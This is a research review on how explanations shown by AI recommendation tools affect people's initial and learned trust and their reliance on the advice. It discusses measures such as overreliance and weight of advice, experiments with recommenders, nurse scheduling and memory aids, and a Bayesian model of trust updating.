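# How explanations affect initial and learned trust in AI recommendations

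## Initial trust, learned trust and how they are measured

Many AI systems make recommendations that a person can follow or reject, such as a diagnosis for a doctor to confirm or code for a programmer to keep. Some of these systems also show explanations of why they made a particular recommendation or how they work in general. Designers often add explanations hoping that people will trust the system more, and sometimes hoping that they will trust it only when it deserves trust. Psychologists and computer scientists have run many experiments to test whether this happens. Their results are hard to compare without knowing which kind of trust the researchers measured, when they measured it, and whether they asked people about it or watched what people did.

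Initial trust is the trust a person has in an AI tool before seeing it work, and learned trust is the trust they form and revise by working with it. For example, a claims handler at a car insurer might be given a tool that recommends either paying each claim or sending it to an investigator. On the first morning, her trust in the tool is shaped by her general attitude to computers, a trainer's praise for the tool, and her knowledge that a wrongly paid claim will count against her. A month later, she has worked through several hundred recommendations and read the investigators' reports on many of the claims she sent them. She has noticed that the tool does well on staged collisions and badly on hail damage, and most of her view of when to follow it now comes from using it.

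### Where trust comes from

The most common model of these sources comes from *Trust in automation* (Hoff and Bashir, 2015), a review of 101 papers containing 127 studies. The papers date from January 2002 to June 2013, before today's language models, and all report experiments in which people used an automated system to reach a goal. The model Hoff and Bashir built from them has three layers.

Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust machines, regardless of the machine or setting. Culture, age and personality shape it. Situational trust depends on the difficulty of the task, the workload, what the person stands to gain or lose, her mood and her confidence in her own judgement. Learned trust comes from what she knows about the particular system. The model divides it into initial and dynamic learned trust, and *User Trust Dynamics* (Yu, Conway and colleagues, 2017) describes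 this division in detail. Initial learned trust rests on what the person knows before first using the system, such as its reputation or brand. Dynamic learned trust develops during use, as she sees how reliable, predictable and useful the system is.

From here on, "learned trust" means only the trust that comes from using the system. "Initial trust" means the trust a person brings to the first use, whether it comes from disposition, situation, reputation or what others have said. The trainer's praise therefore belongs to the handler's initial trust, although Hoff and Bashir would place it under learned trust. Explanations can affect either kind. A talk about how the tool works, given before anyone has used it, can change initial trust, while a reason attached to every recommendation is part of using the tool and so can change learned trust.

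Some experimenters use "initial trust" more loosely, to mean the first ratings people give within a session. Yu and colleagues asked 21 people to spot faulty drinking glasses with the help of four simulated quality monitors, checking 30 glasses with each. Everyone began with a monitor that was always right, then used monitors that were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, in random order. Participants rated their trust after every glass, and the researchers put "initial trust" in the three imperfect monitors at about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they averaged the ratings over five glasses at a time, so even the earliest figure includes some experience of the monitor, and everyone had already checked 30 glasses with the perfect one. If an explanation raised this kind of rating, researchers would need a rating from before the first recommendation to tell whether it had changed what people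 expected beforehand or how they interpreted the first few outcomes.

### Trust, reliance, acceptance and adoption

Most of this research uses John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition of trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose something. The possibility of loss matters because if the handler could check every claim herself without effort, she would have little need to trust the tool. Some philosophers object that people can only rely on an AI system, as they rely on a chair, because real trust requires a partner with motives such as good will. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, reply that people treat AI systems as things they can trust whether or not this is a conceptual mistake, so psychologists still have something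 to study.

Reliance is a behaviour, measured by how far a person follows the system's advice over a run of cases. Acceptance is following one particular recommendation, and adoption is willingness to use the tool at all. Each can differ from the others and from trust. The handler may follow a tool she distrusts because the queue is long, or refer a claim against the advice of a tool she trusts because the sum is large and her name is on the decision. Her employer may also leave her no choice about adopting the tool.

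Researchers do not always distinguish between the terms. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, found articles on programming tools, some with co-authors from companies that profit from adoption, in which a high rate of accepted suggestions counted as trust. They object that a programmer's decision to accept code also depends on time pressure, the task and what would happen if the code failed. Many developers distrust the accuracy of AI assistants but use them anyway. Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, combined 40 studies and found that trust and attitudes predicted people's intention to use AI. "Acceptance" in that title means adoption as the term is used here. Studies of adoption are limited as evidence because someone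 who intends to use a tool may follow good and bad recommendations alike.

Explanations should aim for calibrated trust, which Lee and See describe as trust that matches what the system can actually do. If the aim were simply more trust, the best explanation would be the most persuasive one, and it would do harm whenever the tool was wrong. According to Baltes and colleagues, too much trust can lead to misuse of a system and too little to disuse. Lee and See also describe the resolution of trust, which is how strongly a person's trust responds to differences in the system's capability. Specificity, their third property, is how far trust attaches to a particular function or situation instead of to the system as a whole. The handler who follows the tool on collisions and overrules it on hail has specific trust. A colleague with the same average level of trust, spread evenly over all claims,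 would pay more of the wrong claims.

### Measuring reliance

Experimenters measure reliance by comparing a person's answers with the AI's. In a one-step workflow, the participant sees the advice together with the case. In a two-step workflow, she answers first, then sees the advice and may change her answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers that measured whether people relied on AI when they should have. Twenty used two or more steps and four used a single step, with some papers using both. Researchers have begun to compare the two workflows directly.

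Suppose the claims handler works through 15 claims and the tool gets 11 of them right. She follows 10 of the 11 correct recommendations and 3 of the 4 wrong ones. She writes down her own answer to each claim before seeing the tool's, and the two answers differ on six claims. The tool is right on four of those six, and she switches to its answer on three of those four. It is wrong on the other two, and she switches on one of them.

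| Measure | What it counts | The handler's result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the AI's, out of all cases | 13 of 15, or 87% |
| Switch rate | Changes to the AI's answer, out of all initial disagreements | 4 of 6, or 67% |
| Overreliance | Wrong recommendations followed, out of all wrong recommendations | 3 of 4, or 75% |
| Underreliance | Correct recommendations rejected, out of all correct recommendations | 1 of 11, or 9% |

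The handler agreed with the tool on 87% of claims but caught only one of its four mistakes. Since each claim has just two possible answers, she got 11 right, the 10 correct recommendations she followed plus the one mistake she caught. The tool alone would also have scored 11, so following it blindly would have raised her agreement to 100% without changing her score. Agreement and switching cannot distinguish blind following from good judgement, because neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right. Overreliance and underreliance both account for this. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) defines them as following incorrect advice and not following correct advice. Both rates should be reported, since a person can bring overreliance down to zero by ignoring the tool altogether. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, however, 13 reported overreliance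 and only 8 reported underreliance.

The handler's first answers show that on two of the three wrong recommendations she followed, she had already made the same mistake on her own, so the advice failed to correct her but did not mislead her. For this reason, Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023 to look only at cases where the person and the AI initially disagree and one of them is right. Their "relative AI reliance" is the share of cases in which a person who starts out wrong switches to the AI's correct answer, which the handler did in three of four. Their "relative self-reliance" is the share in which a person who starts out right resists the AI's wrong answer, which she did in one of two. Raees and Papangelis found ten papers that took this approach and ten that used the older count.

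Definitions of overreliance vary. In the appendix to their review, Raees and Papangelis count only the cases where a person changes a correct first answer to a wrong one, and divide these by all initial disagreements. By that formula, the handler's overreliance is one in six, or 17%, not 75%. Two papers could report these different figures for the same behaviour, so comparing overreliance across experiments has to start with checking the denominators.

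When the answer is a number, there is no simple match to count, and researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the handler estimates that a car needs 20 hours of repair work, the tool estimates 40, and she settles on 30. She has moved 10 hours across a gap of 20, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A value of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it fully. The value is above 1 when someone overshoots the advice, negative when someone moves away from it, and undefined when the first estimate already equals the advice. Like the agreement rate, the weight of advice doesn't measure whether following the advice improved the estimate or decision. Moving from 20 to 30 hours improves the handler's estimate if the repair takes 38 hours but makes it worse if the repair takes 22.

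Learned trust is also hard to measure because of who takes part in these experiments and for how long. Raees and Papangelis found that the participants in 20 of the 22 papers were lay people or crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. Most of the experiments measured reliance in each interaction and did not follow how it developed, so they resemble the handler's first day more than her situation after a month.

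### Measuring trust by asking

Researchers measure self-reported trust with questionnaires. A recent one, the Short Trust in Automation Scale, has three items. In the version reproduced in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants rate on a seven-point scale whether they could trust the AI tool, whether they were confident in it and whether it was reliable. Participants in the paper's experiment also used the scale to rate the supporting information shown beside the AI's answers. Separate ratings are useful in research on explanations because a person can trust an explanation but doubt the answer, and a single overall question would not show the difference.

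Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, measured trust with six items, including whether the AI performs competently, whether it behaves consistently and whether the participant can depend on it. Agreement with the last item shows a participant's opinion of the AI, not whether they actually depended on it. The researchers separately asked participants how they had used the AI, with options ranging from doing the task alone to always choosing its suggestion.

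Jian, Bisantz and Drury wrote the questionnaire that researchers use most often in 2000, for automation in general. Scharowski, Brühlmann and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested it with 1,485 people who watched and rated interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. The answers fitted two factors, one for trust and one for distrust, rather than a single scale running from distrust to trust. An explanation might therefore make people less suspicious of an AI without making them confident in it, and researchers who add all the items into one score would miss the difference.

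Another ambiguity is that many scales mix questions about whether people trust a system with questions about how capable it seems, as Everett and colleagues point out. They see this as partly unavoidable, since people who say they trust a system often mean that they judge it capable.

The questionnaires can still be useful. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for competent use of generative AI, reports that McGrath and colleagues found that scores on the three-item scale changed as expected when experimenters varied how trustworthy a system was, and that the scores predicted people's intention to rely on it. But the review cautions that a high or low score does not show that someone judges well. To establish that, a researcher has to know whether the person's trust changes with evidence about the system's performance, and whether their actions fit the risk of the task.

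### How loosely reported trust and reliance go together

Researchers in explainable AI have sometimes used questionnaires and sometimes behavioural measures, but described both as measuring trust. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) warned against this in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*. Reviews have since quantified how far the two kinds of measure diverge.

*The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) combined correlations from 14 articles that measured both people's reported trust in automation and their dependence on it, which this report calls reliance. The weighted average correlation was .15, so differences in trust account for about 2% of the differences in reliance between people. A correlation of 0 would mean no linear relationship, and 1 would mean that reliance rises in exact proportion to trust. Individual results ranged from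 −.23 to .71, but these extremes came from very small samples, of 18 and six people respectively. Trust was somewhat more strongly correlated with monitoring. In the few studies that tracked eye movements, people who reported more trust spent less time looking at what the automation was doing, with an average correlation of −.31.

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), a later journal review, again found the correlation between trust and dependence across people to be "quite low". It also covered experiments that varied the automation's reliability. Greater reliability raised both trust and dependence, but trust ratings rose twice as fast. Using the change in ratings to estimate the change in behaviour would therefore give the right direction but badly overestimate the size.

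In the glass-inspection experiment, Yu and colleagues found correlations between trust and reliance of .92, .86 and .76 for the monitors with 90%, 80% and 70% accuracy, once ratings had settled from about the nineteenth glass onwards. These results are compatible with Patton's because they show whether the group's average trust and average reliance rose and fell together over time. Patton's correlations concern differences between people, which averaging removes. Two claims handlers could both lose trust after a bad week and both follow the tool less, while the more trusting of the two still follows it less often. The experiment's reliance score was also unusual, since it gave the highest value to anyone who consistently did the opposite of what the monitor advised.

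Trust and use tend to be more closely linked when both are measured by questionnaire. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) reports a correlation of .44 between scores on a new trust scale and how often respondents said they used generative AI. This is weak evidence that trust determines which advice people follow, because both measures are self-reported by the same people and frequency of use is closer to adoption than to reliance on particular recommendations.

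The timing of measurement could partly explain why reported trust and reliance on AI are only loosely related. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier studies had found that a person's general propensity to trust does not predict her reliance on AI. The paper proposes a finer test that compares the trust a user reports after one decision with whether she switches to the AI's answer on the next. This design suits learned trust much better than a single questionnaire at the end of a session, but it is less common than one might expect. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a synthesis of studies on AI advice, found that few researchers had measured reliance after people saw the system fail. In the studies it covers, when reported trust fell, reliance did not consistently fall to match.

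Better timing would probably not close the gap, because people have reasons to follow advice other than trust. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight graduate students who described AI as prone to errors but used it heavily, because it was available at two in the morning and nobody would judge them for asking. The same students trusted their teaching assistants but avoided going to them. Eight interviews are too few to show how common this is, but Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural study with a similar pattern, in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones but revised their judgements about equally after advice from either. Hoff and Bashir had already suggested that trust has less bearing on reliance when people cannot judge how much the automation is helping them, and when they have little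 freedom to decide otherwise. So an experiment in which an explanation raises trust ratings is not yet evidence that people will follow more recommendations, let alone that they will follow the right ones.

### The main types of explanation

In experiments on these questions, researchers usually vary what people see next to the tool's recommendation. The recommendation might be to send a claim for a damaged bumper to an investigator.

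| Type | What it shows | For the bumper claim |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | The inputs that counted most towards the recommendation | The policy began nine days before the accident, and the repair bill is twice the usual amount |
| Example-based | Similar past cases and how they turned out | Three earlier claims with the same pattern, all of them fraudulent |
| Counterfactual | A change in the inputs that would have altered the recommendation | With a policy six months old, the tool would have recommended payment |
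| Rule-based | A rule that the case satisfies | Any claim above a set sum within 30 days of the policy's start goes to an investigator |
| Model-based | How the system works in general, across all cases | The tool compares each claim with 200,000 old ones and weighs timing, cost and claims history |
| Written rationale | A short argument in ordinary language | A paragraph on why the timing and the cost together look suspicious |
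| Reasoning trace | The step-by-step text that a language model produces before its answer, in full or as a summary | Several paragraphs that go through the dates, the photographs and the bill before reaching a recommendation |

Many tools also display a confidence figure, such as an 80% chance that the claim is fraudulent. This gives the user a reason to favor one conclusion but doesn't explain the basis for the estimate, and researchers often test it separately. Researchers have studied some types of explanation more than others. Of the 22 papers in Raees and Papangelis's review, 11 used feature-based explanations, six example-based and three model-based.

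Any type of explanation can be wrong independently of the recommendation. Katelyn Morrison and colleagues studied this in 2024 by pairing correct advice with incorrect explanations and the reverse. For example, the tool might be right to flag the bumper claim but display a mistyped policy date, and a handler who spots the error may then reject the correct recommendation.

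## The view that explanations build trust and acceptance

Many designers and researchers expect people to trust an AI tool more, and to accept more of its recommendations, when it explains them. The argument is most persuasive for the first days of use, when people have no record to judge the tool by. Lee and See list three kinds of information that help trust develop: how well a system has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. On her first morning, the claims handler hasn't yet seen how well the tool performs, but an explanation can tell her how it works and what it is for. If the explanation shows that a claim was flagged because the policy began nine days before the accident, she can see that the tool uses the same kind of evidence as an experienced colleague.

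Explanations can also give her an idea of whose interests the tool serves. If every explanation mentioned only the size of the payment, she might suspect that her employer wanted to avoid large payments, even on honest claims. If the explanations also mentioned evidence against the recommendation, she might think the tool more honest. Explanations could also affect acceptance more directly, because she has to put her name to each decision and perhaps defend it to an angry customer. On this view, people reject good advice when they cannot see the reasons for it, so explanations should reduce underreliance.

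### Early experiments

Some of the first tests used expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) asked 20 practising auditors to evaluate the output of a simulated auditing system that offered three types of explanation. A trace listed the steps the system took to reach its conclusion, a justification gave the grounds for those steps, and a strategy explanation described the overall plan for solving the problem. The explanations made the system's conclusions more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes the most.

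Ye and Johnson expected the same result in other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to check. In such fields a tool may never establish a clear record of accuracy, so people have little besides its reasons to judge it by. But the experiment was small, and "acceptance" in the paper's title means a change in what the auditors believed about the system's conclusions. The auditors did not have to act on the advice in a real audit.

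Wang and Benbasat (2007), in *Recommendation Agents for Electronic Commerce*, divided online shoppers' trust in a recommender into three beliefs: competence (it is good at its job), benevolence (it acts in the shopper's interest), and integrity (it is honest). In their laboratory experiment, a program asked shoppers about their needs and recommended a digital camera. Each type of explanation strengthened different beliefs.

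| Explanation | What it told the shopper | Beliefs it raised |
|---|---|---|
| "How" | The reasoning that led from the shopper's needs to the recommended camera | Competence and benevolence |
| "Why" | The purpose of the program's questions and the justification for its final recommendation | Benevolence |
| "Trade-off" | What a feature would cost, such as a higher price for more zoom | Integrity |

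The result for trade-offs makes sense if people judge a program as they would a shop assistant, who seems more honest after mentioning a drawback. Wang and Benbasat call the beliefs "initial", although shoppers formed them while first using the program. The shoppers had not yet used a camera it recommended, so their trust could not depend on how the advice had turned out.

Wang and Benbasat (2016), in *Empirical Assessment of Alternative Designs for Enhancing Different Types of Trusting Beliefs*, later compared the sources of the three beliefs. The program's perceived transparency affected all three, while performance factors, such as the quality of the advice and the effort of using the program, affected only the belief in competence. This is a good argument for explanations even when a tool performs well, since a shopper can think a program is competent without thinking it acts in her interest.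 However, transparency was measured by participants' own impressions, and people who already like a program may also find it more transparent.

### More acceptance without more trust

Cramer, Evers and colleagues (2008), in *The effects of transparency on trust in and acceptance of a content-based...*, measured trust and acceptance separately. Participants chose six works from the collection of the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam for a short talk about their taste in art. As they rated works, a recommender suggested others they might like. One version gave no explanations. In another, a "why" link opened a list of features, such as the artist or theme, that the suggested work shared with works the participant had rated highly. A third showed the system's confidence as a percentage. Each of the 60 people in the analysis used one version.

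Participants with the "why" link included a median of two recommended works in their final six, compared with one for those without explanations. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in the predicted direction, about 1.3% of the time. Median trust was 4.7 on a seven-point scale with explanations and 4.2 without, a difference small enough to be chance in groups of this size. The difference in perceived competence was also small enough to be chance. Cramer and colleagues also asked participants to imagine choosing a free print, either from three works picked by the system or by leafing through a catalogue for two minutes. Ten of the 19 people with explanations chose the system, as did 11 of the 22 without. The percentages made no difference to trust or acceptance.

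The explanations may not account for all of the gain in acceptance. The researchers excluded people in the explanation group who never opened an explanation, but they could not apply the same filter to the other group, which had no explanations. The people who remained in the explanation group may have been more interested in the recommendations to begin with.

The experiment also gives little support to the idea that people accept advice because they understand it. Participants who felt they understood the recommender better did not choose more of its recommendations. Perhaps the explanations worked by pointing out something in a painting that the participant came to like. An earlier experiment by Jonathan Herlocker and colleagues, which Cramer and colleagues describe, fits the idea better. It compared 21 ways of explaining a film recommendation, and some explanations that people found hard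 to understand made them less willing to see the film.

Art is also an unusual setting for testing trust, because people can see at once whether they like a painting and lose very little if the recommendation is poor. The lack of an effect on trust is therefore weaker evidence about insurance or medicine, where people have to act before they know whether the advice is right. Eight weeks later, 53 of the participants answered a follow-up questionnaire, and their trust had not changed in any group. But they had used the recommender in only one session, so they had no further experience on which to base a change in trust.

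Explanations could still have a useful effect even if the average is unchanged. *The effects of transparency on perceived and actual competence of a content-based recommender*, a companion paper by Cramer, Wielinga and colleagues (2008), compared how competent the system seemed with how well it actually worked for each person. The two were related only among people who saw explanations. Explanations may therefore have raised opinions of the system among people it served well and lowered them among people it served badly. This would be closer to calibrated trust than a general increase would be, but it is a different benefit from the one that proponents of this view claim.

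### The correlation across 90 studies

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies from 2017 to 2024 in a meta-analysis that focused on systems other than generative AI. The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218), though elsewhere they give 0.194. They call the correlation "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others, but it is weak by the thresholds they cite, which place weak correlations between 0.1 and 0.3. Differences in explainability would account for about 4% of the differences in trust.

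The narrow confidence interval describes the average correlation, not how much the correlation varies between studies. Atf and Lewis estimate that 78% of the variation in results reflects real differences between studies and the rest is sampling error. They estimate that the true correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.095. If these correlations follow a bell curve, most would lie between 0 and 0.4. A designer who adds explanations to a new tool could therefore see almost no relationship between explanations and trust, or one about twice as strong as the average.

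In an earlier essay, Atf and Lewis accept that explanations can raise initial trust, but they point to many studies in which explanations had no effect on trust or lowered it. They suggest that explanations may fail to build trust because they are too technical, conflict with what a person already believes, or look like an attempt to manipulate her.

Even a strong correlation would not show that explanations cause trust. People who already trust a tool may rate its explanations as clearer. People who find a tool quick and useful may also rate it highly on every question, including those about trust and explanation. The 90 studies also covered very different topics, from data governance to interface design, so "explainability" did not mean the same thing in all of them. To find out whether explanations raise trust, researchers have to control who sees them and compare the results.

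### Adding text to explanation charts

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, ran an experiment of this kind with 128 people recruited online. It used seven charts that explained how models predicted outcomes such as credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards. Most were feature-importance charts, which beginners often find hard to read. Every participant saw the whole set twice, once with the charts alone and once with text beside them, in random order. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the text, which covered what the prediction was for, how to read the chart and what it meant in practice.

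After each chart, participants rated on a five-point scale whether they understood how the model worked and whether they trusted its prediction. With the text, average understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and average trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Participants who rarely used explanation tools gained the most. An earlier run with 63 people and text from an older language model gave similar results.

These ratings are close to initial trust, because participants never worked with the models or saw whether a prediction came true. They do not show what explanations add to a bare recommendation, since participants saw a chart in both conditions.

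Truss and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to examine whether the gain in trust came through understanding. They averaged each participant's ratings over the seven charts, separately with and without text, and worked with the differences:

1. The text raised understanding by 0.351 points.
2. It raised trust by 0.255 points, which is the total effect to account for.
3. Participants whose understanding rose more also gained more trust, at a rate of 0.682 points of trust for each point of understanding.
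4. Multiplying 0.351 by 0.682 gives an indirect effect of 0.239 points, the part of the gain in trust that runs through understanding in the statistical model. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.115 to 0.380.
5. This leaves a direct effect of 0.016 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

About 94% of the gain in trust therefore went together with a gain in understanding, as one would expect if people trust what they understand. But the experiment controlled only whether participants saw the text. It did not vary their understanding independently, so the rate of 0.682 is a correlation and has the same weakness as the correlations in the meta-analysis. A well-written text might have given people a better impression of the model, which then raised both ratings. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not establish the cause.

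They also raise the possibility that the text gave people only an illusion of understanding. The art experiment gives some reason for concern, because Cramer and colleagues found no correlation between how well 21 of their participants thought they understood the recommender and how accurately they could describe it. In the chart experiment, people spent only about 5% longer on the pages with text, a difference that could be due to chance. They may have skimmed the text, or read it and spent less time studying the chart.

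Some of the text also did more than explain, because the researchers had instructed the language model to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. Beside the circuit-board chart, participants read that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in an earlier study. This could reassure readers without helping them understand the model any better.

### Explanations that people like but do not act on

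The main objection to this view is that people can value explanations and still make the same decisions they would have made without them. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern among 16 hospital staff (12 ward managers or assistant ward managers and four nurses). The staff used a prototype that suggested changes to a ward's shift plan, such as giving a particular nurse a day off. Each participant accepted or declined six suggestions that had a short explanatory phrase underneath, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six that did not.

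| Average result | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted, out of six | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in the decision, from 1 to 7 | 5.69 | 5.75 |

Neither difference was statistically significant, nor was the difference in scores on a trust questionnaire. Yet of the 49 comments the researchers classified as about explanations, 32 were positive and only four were negative. Five participants said explanations made them more willing to act on the advice. If Rollwagen and colleagues had relied on interviews alone, they might have concluded that the explanations worked.

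Eye-tracking glasses showed that the explanations did change where people looked. The median share of viewing time spent on the suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. The researchers suspect that the explanations reassured participants, who then did less checking of their own, just as even explanations without content have reassured people in other experiments. This is only one interpretation of the eye movements, but if it is right, an explanation can affect how carefully people decide without changing how often they accept suggestions.

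In the questionnaires, participants who rated the system as more explainable also trusted it more, with a correlation of .71, far above the average in Atf and Lewis's meta-analysis. But adding explanations did not significantly raise trust. Ratings of how practical the system was to use correlated at .67 with both trust and explainability, so participants' general opinion of the system could have produced much of the correlation between the two.

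The experiment had only 16 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. The explanations were also very brief, and three participants didn't notice them. Most participants had long experience of planning shifts and could judge a suggestion from the plan in front of them, so they may have needed explanations less than beginners would. The result is a good counterexample to the claim that explanations people like will change what they accept, but it doesn't show that better explanations would fail too.

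### Trust and the decision to adopt a tool

Defenders of the view can reply that explanations should be judged by whether they lead people to adopt a tool, not by their effect on single decisions. A ward manager may refuse to use a tool if she has no idea how it works. Explanations could then matter a great deal for adoption even if she accepted the same four or five suggestions out of six with or without them.

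There is evidence that trust matters for adoption. *Design of trustworthy online recommendation agents*, Wang's 2005 thesis, found that shoppers who trusted a recommender were more willing to adopt it, partly as a direct effect of trust and partly because they also thought the recommender more useful. In the art experiment, trust correlated at .81 with the intention to use the system again. However, the number of recommended works that people chose was unrelated to whether they would let the system pick for them in future, which supports the distinction between acceptance and adoption that the reply requires.

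However, the reply also depends on explanations raising adoption, and the evidence for this is weaker. Wang concluded that recommenders with explanations and more support for the shopper's own way of choosing were more likely to be adopted, provided that they took little extra effort to use. This result is for the two features together. The art experiment tested explanations on their own and found that they did not significantly increase the intention to use the system again. Participants' choice between the system and the catalogue seemed to depend mostly on whether they could find a work they liked by browsing in the time available, and an explanation of why the system picked a particular work has little bearing on that.

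People may feel a greater need for help at work. Rollwagen and colleagues describe an earlier scheduling system that a hospital had introduced for 156 nurses. The system explained its workload forecasts, and nurses who engaged more with the explanations were more satisfied with it. This finding comes from real use, but it doesn't show whether the explanations made nurses satisfied or satisfied nurses took more interest in the explanations.

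## The view that a system's record matters more than its explanations

Some researchers think that learned trust depends largely on a tool's record, and that explanations add little once people can see how its recommendations turned out. After a month, the claims handler has several hundred outcomes to judge the tool by. An investigator's report on a claim shows directly whether the tool was right, while an explanation is only indirect evidence of accuracy, because a tool can give a sensible reason for a wrong recommendation.

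Early support for this view came from research on industrial automation. In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant over three days and rate their trust after each trial. Trust rose slowly while a pump worked reliably, then dropped sharply after each of two faults. Later experiments with AI also support this view. Papenmeier and colleagues found in 2019 that a classifier's accuracy affected trust more than its explanations did, and *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid*, an experiment on advice about jail terms, found that people trusted accurate models more than inaccurate ones.

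People who hold this view can accept that explanations raise initial trust. Their disagreement with designers who rely on explanations is about later trust. Suppose the handler read good explanations on her first morning and a colleague did not, and both have since seen the same 300 outcomes. On this view, the two should now trust the tool about equally.

### How an ideal learner would update

A simple model from probability theory gives the view a precise form. It treats trust as a belief about how likely the tool is to be right, and adjusts that belief after each outcome:

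new belief = (S × p + c) / (S + c + f)

Here p is the starting belief, c is the number of successes seen so far and f is the number of failures. S is the weight of the starting belief, measured in imaginary past cases. If the handler starts with p = 0.7 and S = 10, she behaves as though she had already seen ten recommendations, seven of them right. Her first real outcome then changes her belief as follows:

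- After one success, it is (7 + 1) / 11 = 0.727.
- After one failure, it is 7 / 11 = 0.636.

The success raises her belief by 0.027, while the failure lowers it by 0.064, more than twice as much. This is reasonable because she expected the tool to be right, so a failure surprises her more than a success. A success raises belief by (1 − p) / (S + 1) and a failure lowers it by p / (S + 1), so the failure has p / (1 − p) times the effect. The two effects are equal when p is 0.5, but at 0.9 a failure has nine times the effect of a success. Anyone who starts out optimistic and learns correctly will therefore react more strongly to failure. Researchers often call this pattern a "negativity bias", but the pattern alone is not evidence of bias.

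The order of outcomes doesn't affect the final belief, because the formula uses only the totals c and f. After three successes and one failure in any order, the handler's belief is 10 / 14, or 0.714. If the failure comes first, her belief drops by 0.064 to 0.636, then rises with each success. If it comes last, her belief first rises to 0.769, then drops by 0.055. Even an ideal learner therefore reacts less to a late error. To show that order has a real effect, researchers have to compare people after they have all seen the same set of outcomes.

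The formula also shows how the effect of an early explanation could fade. Suppose a talk about how the tool works raises the handler's starting belief from 0.7 to 0.9, with S still at 10. Her colleague, who missed the talk, starts at 0.7. After both have seen the same ten outcomes, the gap between their beliefs has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.1, and after 100 outcomes it is less than 0.02. The effect would last longer if the talk also made her more certain, because a larger S slows later learning.

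This argument allows that explanations can be of some use. The formula assumes that the tool is equally likely to be right on every claim, but the handler knows that it does well on collisions and badly on hail. She needs a separate count for each kind of claim, and an explanation might help her see which count a new claim belongs in. The formula also assumes that the tool never changes. After a software update, she would have good reason to give recent outcomes more weight.

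### Reactions to single successes and failures

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) measured how people's trust in an automated aid changed after each outcome. Seventy-five people saw a series of pictures and then took a memory test of 40 trials. In each trial, they chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received the aid's recommendation, and made a final choice. They then learned whether their final choice was right, and therefore whether the aid had been right, and rated their trust in the aid on a scale the researchers converted to 0–100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

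| First choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Failures affected trust more than successes did. When participants' own first and final choices were both right, a wrong recommendation lowered trust about three times as much as a correct one raised it. When both choices were wrong, the ratio was about 2.6. An ideal learner would show similar ratios if it believed the aid had a probability of roughly 0.72 to 0.76 of being right. By the last trial, average trust was 57, 74 and 82 in the groups with the least, middle and most reliable aids. If these ratings are read as percentages, participants reacted to failure about as strongly as an ideal learner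 would. The comparison is rough because a trust rating is not an estimate of accuracy, but it gives little reason to call the stronger reaction to failure a bias.

Two other results fit the formula less well. Participants whose first choice was right lost 5.0 points of trust if they switched to the aid's wrong recommendation, but only 3.7 if they kept their choice, although the aid had made the same mistake in both cases. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, because people judged the aid by how the trial ended for them. Participants also gave the aid more credit for a correct recommendation when their own first choice was wrong (1.9 points) than when it was right (1.2 points). This second reaction may be partly reasonable, because a picture that someone failed to recognise was probably harder, so identifying it correctly is better evidence of the aid's ability.

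The aid's reliability did not significantly affect how strongly people reacted to any single outcome. People ended up trusting the less reliable aids less because those aids failed more often. This is good evidence that trust depends on a system's record when people can see it. It doesn't show whether explanations would have made a difference, since the aid showed only "left" or "right" without a reason.

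### Beliefs that people do not report changing

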